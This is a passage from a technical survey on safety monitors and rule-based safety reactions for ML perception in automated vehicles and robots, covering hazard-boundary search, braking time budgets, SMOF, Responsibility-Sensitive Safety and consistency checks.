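Sharifi and colleagues search for the boundary between harmless and hazardous errors with a method called MLCSHE. A driving scenario u includes the road, the weather and the other vehicles, and B is the ML component's sequence of inputs and outputs during the drive. Simulating u and B together shows how far the car violates a safety requirement, such as keeping 1.5 m from the vehicle in front. The pair (u, B) is unsafe if the violation exceeds a small threshold. The hazard boundary separates safe pairs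 from unsafe ones.

There are far too many pairs of scenarios and ML behaviours to simulate, so MLCSHE uses an evolutionary algorithm with a separate population for each. The algorithm pairs members of the two populations, simulates the pairs and scores them by how close they are to the boundary. It then selects, mixes and slightly alters the best members to produce the next generation. Using two populations makes each search smaller, although every score still depends on the pair.

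The boundary is probabilistic because almost identical situations can end differently. Pedestrians in the simulator move randomly, and a small change in an image can considerably change a neural network's output. MLCSHE therefore estimates the probability that pairs in a region are safe. In tests with the CARLA simulator and Pylot, an open-source driving system, it found a significantly larger number of distinct boundary regions than random search or a standard genetic algorithm, and found them faster.

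A monitor could use such a boundary to ignore flags in situations where no plausible error would be dangerous, and to react early in situations near the boundary. This would reduce unnecessary braking without requiring a better detector. But the monitor needs information about the car's situation, and some of it may come from the flagged component. A boundary found for one version of the driving software may also be wrong for the next.

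### How long a correction can take

A correction is useful only if the car can still stop when it fails. The time available is

T = (d − v·t − v²/(2a)) / v,

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. The last two terms in the brackets are the distance covered during the delay and the braking distance.

In the running example, suppose the car brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 seconds, which is more cautious than the earlier assumption of hard braking without delay. At 50 km/h, the car covers 7 m during the delay and 16 m while braking, 23 m in total. This leaves 17 m of the 40 m, or about 1.2 seconds, to attempt a correction. If the brake command comes later, the car hits the pedestrian.

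The time available for a correction changes quickly with speed and distance. At 40 m, it is 3.6 seconds at 30 km/h, but there is none at 70 km/h because the car needs 41 m to stop. At 50 km/h and 25 m, it is only 0.14 seconds, roughly one image.

Checks that run on every image can fit into 1.2 seconds. SMIRK's pedestrian recognition took a median of 22 milliseconds per image and at most 52. Replacing a label with a coarser one would also fit, but the emergency-landing drone's full-resolution check takes 0.5 to 2.6 seconds and might finish too late. Waiting for further flags also uses up part of the 1.2 seconds.

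The system needs the distance d to calculate T. If the detector may have missed someone, d has to come from another sensor. For example, if lidar shows 40 m of clear road, the car can use 40 m as the smallest possible distance to a stationary obstacle in its lane.

### Weighing braking against correction

A flag rarely confirms that there is an obstacle, so the system has to compare the harm of a possible collision with the harm of unnecessary braking. The numbers in the following comparison are invented for illustration.

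Let p be the probability that the flag hides a real obstacle, and H the harm of hitting it. Braking avoids a share e of that harm and has a cost B, which includes discomfort, delay and the risk of a rear-end collision. A correction succeeds with probability q and costs nothing. The expected harm is then

- p(1 − e)H + B for braking, and
- p(1 − q)H for correction.

Suppose p = 0.01, H = 1,000, e = 0.8 and q = 0.5. Correction then has an expected harm of 5. If the road behind is empty and B is 2, braking has an expected harm of 4 and is the better choice. If a lorry is following closely and B is 50, braking has an expected harm of 52, and correction is much better.

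The two expressions are equal when B = p(e − q)H, which is 3 in this example, and braking is better when B is lower than that. If correction succeeds at least as often as braking avoids the harm (q ≥ e), braking is not better for any positive B. With B = 50, braking would be better only if p were above about 17%. A monitor that raises fewer false alarms increases p, so it can change which reaction is best even if the correction method and the brakes stay the same.

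The value p = 0.01 is not unusually pessimistic. Suppose the detector misses a relevant obstacle in one of every 10,000 images, and the monitor flags 80% of these images and 0.8% of the others. Then only about 1% of the flagged images contain a relevant obstacle that the detector missed. If the monitor flagged 5% of the other images instead of 0.8%, p would fall to 0.16%, and braking would be the better reaction only if B were below about 0.5.

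The model leaves out time, although a correction that takes a second and then fails reduces the share of harm that braking can still avoid. The model also treats the two reactions as alternatives, although a car can slow down while it attempts a correction. It does not include the harm a bad correction can cause, for example by deleting a real pedestrian from the list. Successive flags are also related, so a system cannot treat each one as a separate gamble with the same odds.

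Using a single scale for H and B also hides an ethical choice, because someone has to decide how many minor passenger injuries are as bad as one pedestrian's death. An average gives little weight to rare disasters. *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (2023) offers a partial alternative for traffic signs. It assigns a loss to each possible confusion of two signs and calculates how severe the loss could be at a chosen confidence level, so designers can decide how much of the unlikely end of the range to consider.

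### Choosing a reaction

The table applies these considerations to a car travelling at 50 km/h, with the same braking assumptions as the time budget. The pairings are engineering judgements, not test results.

| Error | Time left for a correction | Available fallback | Fitting reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost pedestrian in the lane at 40 m | 1.2 s | lidar that measures a clear lane | discard the box, but do not accelerate until new images confirm that the lane is clear |
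| Known pedestrian at 40 m disappears from the list | 1.2 s | last measured position | put the pedestrian back on the list and brake for them |
| Possible missed pedestrian at an unknown position | unknown | lidar that measures the free distance | slow down until the car can stop within that distance |
| Possible missed pedestrian at an unknown position | unknown | no independent sensor | slow down at once, and begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre if the flag persists |
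| Car or truck ahead, moving at a similar speed | several seconds | coarser class | report "vehicle" and keep a longer gap |
| Pedestrian or post at the kerb at 40 m | 1.2 s | planner's rule for pedestrians | assume a pedestrian and slow down |
| Unknown object in the lane at 25 m | 0.1 s | emergency brake | brake hard without trying to identify it |
| Fog gradually becoming too thick for the camera | tens of seconds | attentive driver | slow down, ask the driver to take over, and begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre if there is no response |

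## How do rule-based methods decide on a reaction?

Suppose an automated car has one safety rule to brake if the car in front is too close and another to speed up if the car behind is too close. In dense traffic, these rules can require the car to brake and speed up at the same time. Masson (2019) uses this example in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* to explain why engineers have to check safety rules against each other as well as individually.

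Rule-based methods give engineers a procedure for choosing reactions. The Safety Monitoring Framework (SMOF) derives rules for a particular robot from an analysis of its hazards. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a ready-made set of driving rules with formulas for safe distances. In both, the trigger is a measured condition, such as the distance to an obstacle, and no ML monitor has to raise a flag. (A flag could still be an input to SMOF, because Masson allows the status of a component as an observation.)

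### From a hazard to a safety invariant

LAAS-CNRS, a public research laboratory in Toulouse, developed SMOF for robots and vehicles that work around people. The laboratory's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* explains that engineers usually wrote safety rules ad hoc, and that existing monitors had very few possible reactions, such as an irreversible power cut. Cutting the power is not always safe. Masson cites research in which most accidents between people and robots involved a robot crushing someone against an object. A robot that shuts down in that position leaves the person trapped.

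SMOF starts with a hazard analysis. Engineers draw diagrams of the robot's tasks and combine each step with guide words such as "no", "later" or "other than". In one of Masson's case studies, a robot from the French company Sterela checks the lights along airport runways. Combining "load the map" with "other than" gives a deviation in which the operator loads the wrong map, and the robot might then drive into a prohibited zone. Of the 1,623 potential deviations analysed, 97 could do harm, and Masson and her colleagues extracted ten hazards from these.

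The monitor could address only four of these ten hazards. It could not, for example, keep the robot off a runway where planes are landing, which requires the control tower to confirm the mission. For each of the four, engineers write a safety invariant, a condition that must always hold, using only quantities that the monitor can observe. For the hazard of entering a prohibited zone, the invariant is a minimum distance from the zone. Masson notes that there is no established method for turning hazards into invariants, so it depends on the engineers' expertise.

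### Warning states and interventions

Situations that violate the invariant are catastrophic states, and the model treats them as irreversible. Engineers then add a safety margin. Situations inside the margin are warning states, from which the robot could reach a catastrophic state in the next step. All other situations are safe states.

For example, a robot that must stay below 1.5 m/s, with a margin of 0.3 m/s, is in a safe state below 1.2 m/s, a warning state from 1.2 m/s up to 1.5 m/s, and a catastrophic state from 1.5 m/s upwards. The model leaves out finer differences in speed, which keeps it small enough to check completely. The margin has to cover the worst case, including the time the monitor needs to detect that the robot has reached 1.2 m/s and the time the robot needs to respond.

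In a warning state, the monitor can intervene. Masson divides interventions into interlocks and safety actions. An interlock forbids a change, such as further acceleration, and the robot may remain in the warning state. A safety action, such as braking, changes what the robot is doing and can return it to a safe state. In a Simplex architecture, a second controller takes over, but most SMOF interventions affect only one quantity and leave the rest to the main controller.

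An intervention works only if certain preconditions hold. Braking when the speed has just crossed 1.2 m/s keeps the robot below 1.5 m/s, but braking at 1.49 m/s may be too late. An interlock that stops an arm from extending works only while the arm is still folded. A safety rule assigns one or more interventions to a warning state, and a strategy is the set of rules for one invariant.

### Leaving the robot free to work

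A robot with permanently locked brakes is safe but useless, so SMOF looks for strategies that are permissive as well as safe. A strategy is permissive to the extent that its safety rules leave the system free to do its work. SMOF's basic model does not describe that work, so SMOF tests which states the robot can still reach.

SMOF's requirements are formulas in computation tree logic, a notation for statements about possible futures. In these formulas, "cata" means the robot is in a catastrophic state, and s is any non-catastrophic state.

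- Safety is AG(¬cata): the robot can never reach a catastrophic state.
- Universal permissiveness is AG(EF(s)) for every s: from every state the robot can reach, some path leads to s.
- Simple permissiveness is EF(s) for every s: some path leads from the initial state to s.

An emergency stop that only a person can release may satisfy simple permissiveness, because the robot could move before the stop. It does not satisfy universal permissiveness, because the robot cannot move afterwards.

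A search program looks for strategies by building a tree in which each level assigns a combination of interventions to one more warning state. The model checker NuSMV tests the candidates by examining every state that the model can reach. The search abandons a branch as soon as it can no longer lead to a solution. This pruning is essential because the number of candidates grows quickly with the number of warning states. Two interventions allow four combinations per warning state (neither, either one, or both), which gives 64 strategies for three warning states and more than 10⁵⁶ for 94.

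Engineers repeat the process for each invariant and then combine the models. They specify which interventions are incompatible, such as braking and accelerating, and the model checker verifies that the rules never apply them together. This check would find the conflict between the car's two rules.

### A robot with a laser rangefinder

For example, a delivery robot uses a laser rangefinder to measure the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead. The robot drives at up to 1 m/s, accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s², and takes 0.2 seconds to begin braking. The obstacles do not move. The safety invariant is that the distance must never fall below 0.3 m.

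From top speed, the robot covers 0.2 m before the brakes act and 0.5 m while braking. The margin therefore has to be 0.7 m deep, and the warning states begin at 1.0 m. The monitor can intervene either by braking the robot to a stop or by preventing it from starting forward when it is standing or reversing.

| Distance ahead | Motion | Kind of state | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m or more | any | safe | none |
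| 0.3 m to 1.0 m | forward | warning | brake to a stop |
| 0.3 m to 1.0 m | standing or reversing | warning | forbid starting forward |
| less than 0.3 m | any | catastrophic | none, because the rules keep the robot from getting here |

The robot needs both rules. Without the interlock, a robot standing 0.31 m from a wall could start forward and cross the limit before the brakes acted. Only the braking rule slows a robot that arrives at 1 m/s.

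If the only intervention were a full stop that lasted as long as an obstacle was inside the margin, the robot would be safe but could never leave, because the obstacle does not move. With the interlock, it can reverse along the path it came by and then drive somewhere else. The two rules in the table are therefore universally permissive, while the full stop satisfies only simple permissiveness.

People require a larger margin because they move. The robot takes 1.2 seconds to stop from top speed, and a person walking toward it at 1.5 m/s covers 1.8 m in that time, so the warning states would have to begin at 2.8 m. Even then, no rule could prevent someone from walking up to a stationary robot, so the invariant would have to apply only while the robot is moving, as the collision invariant for the Sterela robot does.

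### When the search finds no satisfactory rules

The German company KUKA built a manufacturing robot with an arm on a mobile platform, which carries boxes around a factory it shares with workers. According to *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)* (Masson, Machin and colleagues, 2016), the robot's hazard analysis contained 100 entries with some degree of severity and led to 13 invariants. The monitor could handle seven of them.

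One of these invariants forbids the robot to extend its arm while the platform is moving faster than a set limit. When braking was the only intervention available, SMOF found no strategy that was both safe and permissive. Braking whenever the speed entered the margin kept the robot below the limit even when its arm was folded and driving fast was harmless. Adding an arm lock solved the problem. When the speed enters the margin, the monitor brakes if the arm is extended and locks the arm if it is folded.

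For another invariant, SMOF found no safe strategy. The robot carries open boxes, and parts can fall out if it tilts a box too far. The monitor could stop the arm from rotating, but it could not stop an already tilted gripper from picking up a box. The engineers could weaken the invariant to exclude the storage area, where parts would fall only a short distance. Giving the monitor a gripper lock made this compromise unnecessary.

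The Sterela robot drives along the runway at night, using an arm at its side to hold a light sensor over the lamps. The monitor could keep it out of prohibited zones only by stopping it completely, which left it stuck at the edge of the zone. Masson accepted simple permissiveness here, so a person has to move the robot before it can continue. She argues that stopping makes sense because a controller that has driven the robot this close to a prohibited zone may well be malfunctioning.

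Preventing collisions was harder because the robot has to drive very close to the lamps to measure them, so its normal work takes place in warning states. The original laser scanners could not distinguish a lamp, which fits under the arm, from a person, who does not. Adding a lidar to the arm solved this problem. *Synthesis of safety rules for active monitoring* presents the project as an example of how safety can affect a robot's development.

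Even with the new sensor, the robot would have stopped at the first lamp if a full stop had been the only available intervention. So Masson and the Sterela engineers added an intervention that prevents the robot from turning closer to the lamps. SMOF then found a safe and permissive strategy in a simplified model with one obstacle and 16 warning states.

A more realistic model allowed several obstacles at once and had 94 warning states. A thorough search did not finish in a reasonable time, and a faster but incomplete search ended after 4 minutes without a solution. Masson then wrote the rules by hand, using the simplified model as a guide, and NuSMV confirmed that they were safe and universally permissive.

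### Diagnosing a failed search

When the original SMOF tool found no solution, it did not report why. Masson added a diagnosis that lists the states a safe strategy makes unreachable and identifies the interventions responsible. The diagnosis showed that, with braking as the only intervention, the Sterela robot could never move with a lamp under its arm, so it could not do its job. With the same restriction, the KUKA robot could not drive above the speed limit with its arm folded, but it could still reach every other state and may not need that one.

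Masson also let engineers tune permissiveness to the robot's tasks. Instead of requiring that the KUKA robot be able to reach every non-catastrophic state, they can require only that it be able to cruise, move slowly, fold its arm and extend its arm. With these requirements, SMOF also accepts the strategy that uses only the brakes, so the monitor never has to interfere with the arm. *Tuning permissiveness of active safety monitors for autonomous systems* also reports that SMOF can find more strategies when it takes the tasks into account.

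If there is still no solution, engineers can relax the requirement for one task. They might accept that an emergency stop prevents further driving until a person intervenes, but still require that the robot can use its arm. This shows which tasks the robot will lose, whereas switching the whole model to simple permissiveness does not. LAAS-CNRS describes this tuning as very useful in practice, because universal permissiveness often rules out every strategy. The laboratory has also applied SMOF to a livestock-feeding robot from the company Kuhn.

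Masson's last addition is a method for suggesting new interventions. It starts with an ideal intervention that blocks only the step into a catastrophic state. For the KUKA arm, this would let the robot drive fast or extend its arm, but never both at once. Controlling two quantities together this precisely would be hard to implement reliably, so the method proposes interventions that each affect one quantity, such as a speed limit or a lock on the arm. Engineers then remove or change any they cannot build. Masson defined the algorithms and worked through an example by hand, but had not yet implemented this part in software.

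### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

SMOF requires a new analysis for every type of robot, whereas RSS, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues introduced in 2017, provides rules for road traffic in general. It turns the legal duty of care into formulas for safe distances and prescribes what a car must do when the distance becomes too short. *Safe and Protected* (Hoffmann, Fröhlich and colleagues, 2026) counts 25 key concepts in RSS. The framework covers both straight roads and less structured surroundings.

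For two cars driving in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

d = [v_r·ρ + ½·a_max·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_max)²/(2·β_min) − v_f²/(2·β_max)]₊

where

- v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car,
- ρ is the rear car's response time,
- a_max is the highest acceleration of the rear car during the response time,
- β_min is the deceleration at which the rear car then brakes, at the least,
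- β_max is the hardest braking expected of the front car, and
- [ ]₊ means that a negative result counts as zero.

The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers during its response time. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance.

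Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds and the rear car can accelerate at 2 m/s². The rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m during the response time, reaches 21 m/s, and needs another 55.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m. The safe distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 m.

If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car may accelerate at no more than 2 m/s² during the response time, and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. In SMOF's terms, too small a gap is a warning state and braking is its assigned intervention. A similar formula gives the safe distance to cars at the side.

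The result depends heavily on the assumed braking rates. If the front car could brake at only 4 m/s², like the rear car, the safe distance would be 15.4 m instead of 40.4 m. A high β_max protects against more drivers, but leaves gaps that other cars will move into.

If the car in the running example treated the pedestrian as a stationary car, it would need a distance of 34.9 m at 50 km/h, using the same values for the rear car. The pedestrian is 40 m away, so the rule would require a response after about 0.4 seconds.

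The formula compares only where the cars stop, so it can give a safe distance that is too short. Suppose the rear car is driving at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car is driving at 15 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s². If both start braking at the same time, the rear car stops in 25 m and the front car in 37.5 m, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car is faster at first and gains 2.5 m in the first second, so it would hit the front car if the gap were smaller than that. Hoffmann and colleagues cite Sidorenko and colleagues, who derive separate formulas for a rear car that can brake harder than the front car.

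### Enforcing RSS in simulated traffic

In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues tested RSS as a filter on the decisions of AI driving agents. At each step, the agent chooses to speed up, slow down, keep its speed or change lanes. If the gap to the car in front is no larger than the RSS distance, the filter overrides this choice and slows the car down. Another rule speeds the car up if the gap is well above that distance.

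The experiments used an ordinary agent, trained to drive fast without crashing, and an adversarial agent, trained to cause crashes. Each combination of agent and rules had 50 runs of up to 100 seconds. The table gives the average distance covered on a single-lane road with one decision per second.

| Rules | Ordinary agent | Adversarial agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 km | 0.08 km, with a crash in every run |
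| Brake below a fixed worst-case distance | 0.08 km | 1.34 km |
| Brake below the RSS distance | 0.89 km | 1.47 km |
| Brake below the RSS distance, speed up when far away | 1.44 km | 1.47 km |

The worst-case rule always assumes that the car is driving at its top speed and that the car in front is stationary. With the ordinary agent, it nearly eliminated useful driving. The car braked early and fell so far behind that it could no longer detect the car in front. The filter then switched off, and the agent itself slowed the car to a standstill. The adversarial agent always tried to speed up, so it still covered 1.34 km under the same rule. How much driving a rule permits can therefore depend on the controller it supervises.

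Across all the experiments, there were 210 crashes in 400 runs without the filter and one crash in 800 runs with it. The adversarial agent caused 200 of the 210 crashes, which makes the comparison less impressive. The ordinary agent crashed only on the multi-lane road, in 10 of 100 runs without the filter and in none of 100 with it. With no crashes in 100 runs, the true rate could still be around 3%.

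The one crash with the filter occurred because the simulator reported only the four nearest vehicles ahead. Vehicles in other lanes filled those places, so the filter received no information about the vehicle ahead in the controlled car's lane until too late. Bombarda and colleagues doubled the number of decisions per second and found no crashes in those runs or in 50 additional ones. The filter took about 0.03 seconds per decision.

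Hoffmann and colleagues' system addresses a different problem, a car that is about to lose some of its braking power. Modern vehicles have protection mechanisms that detect early signs of a fault and may limit a component. The system estimates how soon such a mechanism will act and adjusts the RSS values in advance. If the rear car in the earlier example could brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², its safe distance would rise from 40.4 m to 58.8 m. With early warning, the car can widen the gap gradually. The run-time checks used less than 1% of the computer's processing capacity.

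### Reasons that engineers can check

With explicit rules, engineers know in advance how the system will respond in each warning state, and they can trace the response to a reason. The Sterela robot stops near a prohibited zone because the hazard analysis found that an operator might load the wrong map. If the airport introduced a reliable map check, engineers would know which rule to reconsider.

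Explicit rules also let designers calculate the effect of a design decision. Uber had programmed a one-second delay into its test vehicle. If the rear car in the RSS example took that much longer to respond, the safe distance would rise from 40.4 m to 73.4 m. A designer who wanted the delay would have to make the car keep the larger gap or accept that a safe stop was no longer guaranteed.

Engineers can find mistakes by reading the rules, even after the rules have passed model checking. Bombarda and colleagues used a model checker to prove that their filter chooses the prescribed action for each distance, but this does not prove that the action is safe. Their multi-lane rule moves the car to the right whenever no vehicle is ahead in the right-hand lane, without checking for a vehicle approaching from behind. This omission would be much harder to find in the weights of a neural network.

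A rule can still trigger the wrong response if its input is wrong. In Bombarda and colleagues' tests, the simulator supplied the positions and speeds directly. Hoffmann and colleagues note that RSS does not account for perception errors such as a missed object.

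## Why are safety rules hard to write for complex ML perception?

The safety rules for the KUKA and Sterela robots depend on speeds, distances and arm positions, which simple sensors can measure. A rule that depends on whether an object is a pedestrian usually needs an ML model to classify the object, and that model may be the component the rule is meant to guard against.

### Measuring what the rule is about

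Ferreira and colleagues compare a factory robot with a car. For the robot, engineers can turn the objective "never hit a person" into a rule that compares its braking distance with the distance to the nearest object a laser senses. The robot then stops for everything in its way, which is usually acceptable in a factory.

The same approach fails for a car's emergency brake because a laser cannot distinguish pedestrians from moving vehicles, so a laser rule would stop the car far too often. A camera records the difference, but nobody can write the rule in terms of pixels. A full-HD colour image has about 6 million brightness values, and a different coat changes many of the values that depict a pedestrian. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that engineers have to monitor the ML model itself, with requirements on its input, activations or output. The rule then relies on signals from a model that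 may be wrong.

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, reply that preventing collisions does not require AI. They would use ML for functions such as adaptive cruise control, and lidar or radar with simple rules for collision avoidance. If the ML component then behaved unexpectedly, it would trigger the safety function. They would regard this as a reliability problem, much easier to manage than a safety problem. Their proposal for lane keeping is less practical because it would require rebuilding the roads to include a cable that sensors on the car can detect.

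For collisions, their reply is stronger than the survey's example suggests. Two laser measurements a tenth of a second apart show roughly how fast an object is approaching, and radar measures that speed directly. With a rule based on distance and speed, such as the RSS formula, the car can follow a moving vehicle and stop for a person standing in the lane without classifying either. But such a rule cannot distinguish a post beside the lane from a pedestrian waiting to cross.

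Even detecting an obstacle in the lane takes some interpretation. *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, gives the example of snow, which reflects laser light. If a monitor brakes only when at least 10% of the laser points are close to the car, it will miss a motorcycle that accounts for fewer. If it is more sensitive, it may brake for snowflakes on an empty road. Software can filter out the snow, but the filter makes the monitor more complex.

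Chow and colleagues want a monitor to be verifiable (small enough to prove correct), honest (intervening only when necessary) and sound (keeping the vehicle safe in a wide range of typical conditions). They argue that a conventional monitor cannot be all three, because being both honest and sound takes sophisticated perception. Automatic emergency braking is simple but may brake too late. RSS can be honest and sound if it uses the car's full perception system, but engineers cannot verify that system. The argument rests on the limits of current technology rather than on a proof, so a better sensor could weaken it.

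### Writing down what a pedestrian is

To prove that software is correct, engineers need a precise description of what it should do. Chow and colleagues point out that engineers use ML for perception because they have no short, explicit description of the right output for every image. Slides from Fraunhofer IKS (2022), a German research institute, describe the data as the specification. However many images are labelled, the labels give the correct output only for those images and do not define it for new ones.

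Verification tools can prove a narrower property, pointwise robustness, meaning that a model's answer for one image stays the same if the pixels change by less than a set amount. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that such a proof does not support the claim that the whole system is robust. A proof for one photograph of a pedestrian does not cover the same person turning sideways, which changes the pixels by much more. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest that vision models may be "intrinsically unverifiable" against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety, although engineers could in principle formulate such properties for planning.

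However, a safety rule can state something that must be true of any pedestrian without defining what a pedestrian is. For example, it can state that a person does not vanish for a tenth of a second. Engineers can also specify how large perception errors may be and how often they may occur. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019), Czarnecki and Salay treat perception as a form of measurement and use its uncertainty to define safety requirements.

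Engineers can test such a requirement on labelled data without defining a pedestrian, because people can usually recognise one. But the result applies only to the test set. In a later talk, *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, Czarnecki notes that the true accuracy is unknowable and that engineers have to estimate the uncertainty.

### Leaving room for a margin

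SMOF places a warning state before every catastrophic state, so the monitor can intervene in time. This works for distance because distance changes gradually. If d is the distance to an obstacle, v the highest closing speed and Δ the time between measurements, then

|d(t + Δ) − d(t)| ≤ v·Δ.

A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h and taking ten images a second gets 1.4 m closer to a stationary pedestrian between images. Engineers can use this distance to calculate how deep the margin has to be.

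A class label has no such bound. A detector can output "pedestrian" for one image and "post" for the next, with no intermediate output to serve as a warning. The Fraunhofer slides list sensitivity to small input changes as a problem even for correct outputs. The monitor can use the confidence score instead of the label, which gives it a continuous number, but the score can also drop from 0.9 to 0.1 between one image and the next, or stay high while the label is wrong.

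Engineers can build the safety margin into the car's speed and position, because the catastrophic state is the collision, not the wrong label. With the 0.5-second delay and 6 m/s² braking assumed earlier, the car needs 23 m to stop from 50 km/h and 10 m from 30 km/h. If the label on an object at the kerb changes from "post" to "pedestrian" when it is 15 m away, the car can stop before reaching it at 30 km/h but not at 50 km/h.

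The margin is therefore available, but only if the car slows down. On a street with a post every 20 m, a car that slowed for each one in case it was a pedestrian would never get back to 50 km/h.

### Trusting the monitor's inputs

Rule synthesis often assumes that the monitor's inputs are correct. Czarnecki identifies this problem in the following-distance rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the framework, names neural networks as a major source of error in the values the rules use. In *Perceptual Risk-Aware Adaptive Responsibility Sensitive Safety for Autonomous Driving*, Li, Wu and colleagues warn that ignoring the risk of such errors can make a car's behaviour unsafe or inefficient.

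Engineers can allow for a measurement error of known size by assuming the worst value in its range. In the earlier RSS example, two cars drive at 20 m/s and the safe distance is 40.4 m. If the front car's measured speed may be off by 2 m/s, the calculation has to use 18 m/s for that car, and the safe distance rises to 45.1 m.

A safety rule that allows for several uncertainties at once can become restrictive. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast find that handling the worst case in RSS may greatly reduce permissiveness, and that safety cannot always be guaranteed. They consider conditions that change while a car is braking especially hard to handle. For example, if a slippery stretch might limit the rear car's braking to 2 m/s², its safe distance is 95.5 m. In dense traffic, other cars would constantly move into that gap.

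Widening the margin also does nothing for a missed object, because the software never applies the formula to it.

### Counting the combinations

Masson writes that autonomous systems need many safety rules because their surroundings are unstructured and hazards have varied sources. Her examples are two accidents involving Knightscope security robots. In 2016, a robot failed to detect a toddler who had fallen over at a shopping centre and drove into him. In 2017, a robot of the same model fell down a flight of stairs into a fountain.

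The number of states grows quickly with the number of objects in a scene. Suppose a street scene contains ten objects, and each has one of five classes, one of four distance ranges and one of three kinds of movement. Each object then has 60 possible states, and the scene has 60¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁷. If the detector can also perceive each object correctly, miss it, misplace it or mislabel it, the total rises to about 6 × 10²³. SMOF's thorough search did not finish in a reasonable time even on a robot model with 94 warning states.

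Most rules do not depend on the whole scene. RSS applies its distance formula to each nearby car separately, so ten cars require ten calculations, though engineers still have to check that the responses to different cars are compatible. Engineers can also focus on the errors that a simulation search has found to be hazardous. Ferreira and colleagues suggest building separate monitors for particular regions of the state space, which could make each monitor more effective.

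These methods help only with hazards that engineers have included in the model. If they consider only people who are standing or walking, splitting the model into smaller parts does not add a rule for a child lying on the floor.

### Keeping up with retraining

Engineers sometimes write rules around a model's known errors. Suppose a detector often mistakes fire hydrants for children, so engineers add a rule that ignores very small "children" at the kerb unless lidar detects movement. Retraining may fix this error, and the rule would then only suppress correct detections of children who are standing still. Engineers also can't predict the retrained model's errors from the old model's. Ferreira and colleagues cite research showing that even two networks trained on the same data may learn different features.

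Bloomfield and colleagues recommend reviewing a vehicle's hazard analysis, which in their method also covers security, whenever a safety-related component changes. A fleet that receives a new perception model every month would therefore need a review every month.

Winther and Fredriksen avoid the problem by treating the AI as a black box. One of their designs works like the Simplex architecture, with an existing, trusted controller as the fallback. The safety argument has to show that the switch to this controller works in time, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with it. The argument does not depend on how the AI works, so the AI can keep learning during operation, like Phan and colleagues' retrained network.

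For a perception model, this works only if the monitor and the existing controller have another way to measure the surroundings. The design also limits what the AI can achieve. Winther and Fredriksen point out that an output monitor will discard anything outside its rules, even when the AI's output is better than a conventional controller's. Monitoring the system's state instead leaves the AI more freedom, because the monitor can wait until the last possible moment to intervene.

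### Checking outputs for consistency

Consistency rules flag outputs that contradict each other, so developers don't have to specify the correct output. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, call these rules model assertions. An assertion is a function that takes the recent inputs and outputs of one or more models and returns a severity score, where zero means it found no error. Developers write one when they notice a model repeating the same kind of mistake.

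While building a video system, Kang and colleagues noticed that the boxes around cars flickered. Their rule flags any object that disappears from the output and reappears within a time T. A car does not leave a street and return within 0.3 seconds, so the detector has probably missed it in between. Software can then fill in the missing box using the images before and after the gap.

This works well for recorded video, but in a moving car the flag comes late. In a case like the 12-image glare incident, the rule cannot identify the gap as flicker until the pedestrian reappears. T also has to be longer than the gap, or the rule raises no flag. The rule could instead raise a flag at the first missing image, but then it would do so whenever a pedestrian walked behind a van.

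Another assertion compares two sensors at the same instant. It projects the boxes from a lidar-based detector onto the camera image and counts those that do not overlap any camera box. If the camera's detector has never found the pedestrian but the lidar's has, this rule raises a flag immediately. Kang and colleagues' published version does not count camera boxes without a lidar match, so it would not flag a false detection from the camera. When the sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the flag does not identify which.

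Kang and colleagues evaluated assertions for driving, video analysis, television news and heart recordings. Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code, and 88% to 100% of the flags marked real errors. Some of these errors were among the model's most confident outputs, so a monitor based on the model's uncertainty would have missed them.

The percentages do not measure how many errors the assertions missed. A rule that caught one error and missed a thousand could still score 100%. If fog hides a pedestrian from both sensors in every image, the outputs are consistent, so a consistency check would not reveal the error. Chow and colleagues similarly point out that a failing controller can pass sanity checks.

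Ferreira and colleagues describe other sources for such rules. Harper and colleagues translated clauses of the highway code into logical assertions, and Chen and colleagues learned from data which box sizes are normal in each part of the image. Rabiee and Biswas compared the plans a robot would make from its cameras with those based on a supervisory sensor. Comparing plans has the advantage of ignoring perception errors that would not change what the robot does.

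### Acting safely in every possible world

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues extended RSS to uncertain perception in *PURSS* (2020). In standard RSS, perception supplies one description of the scene, s, and the rules determine Safe(s), the set of actions that are safe in it. In the extended version, perception supplies a set S of all descriptions that are credible at a chosen confidence level. The car may take an action only if it is safe in every one of them:

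Safe(S) = ⋂ Safe(s), taken over all s in S.

The symbol ⋂ stands for the intersection, the actions that all the sets have in common. If S contains the real scene and the other assumptions of RSS hold, any action in Safe(S) is safe in reality, even when perception does not identify which scene in S is the real one.

Czarnecki explains that software can build the set by replacing the class with a broader one, turning each distance or speed into an interval, and calculating other quantities from the ends of these intervals.

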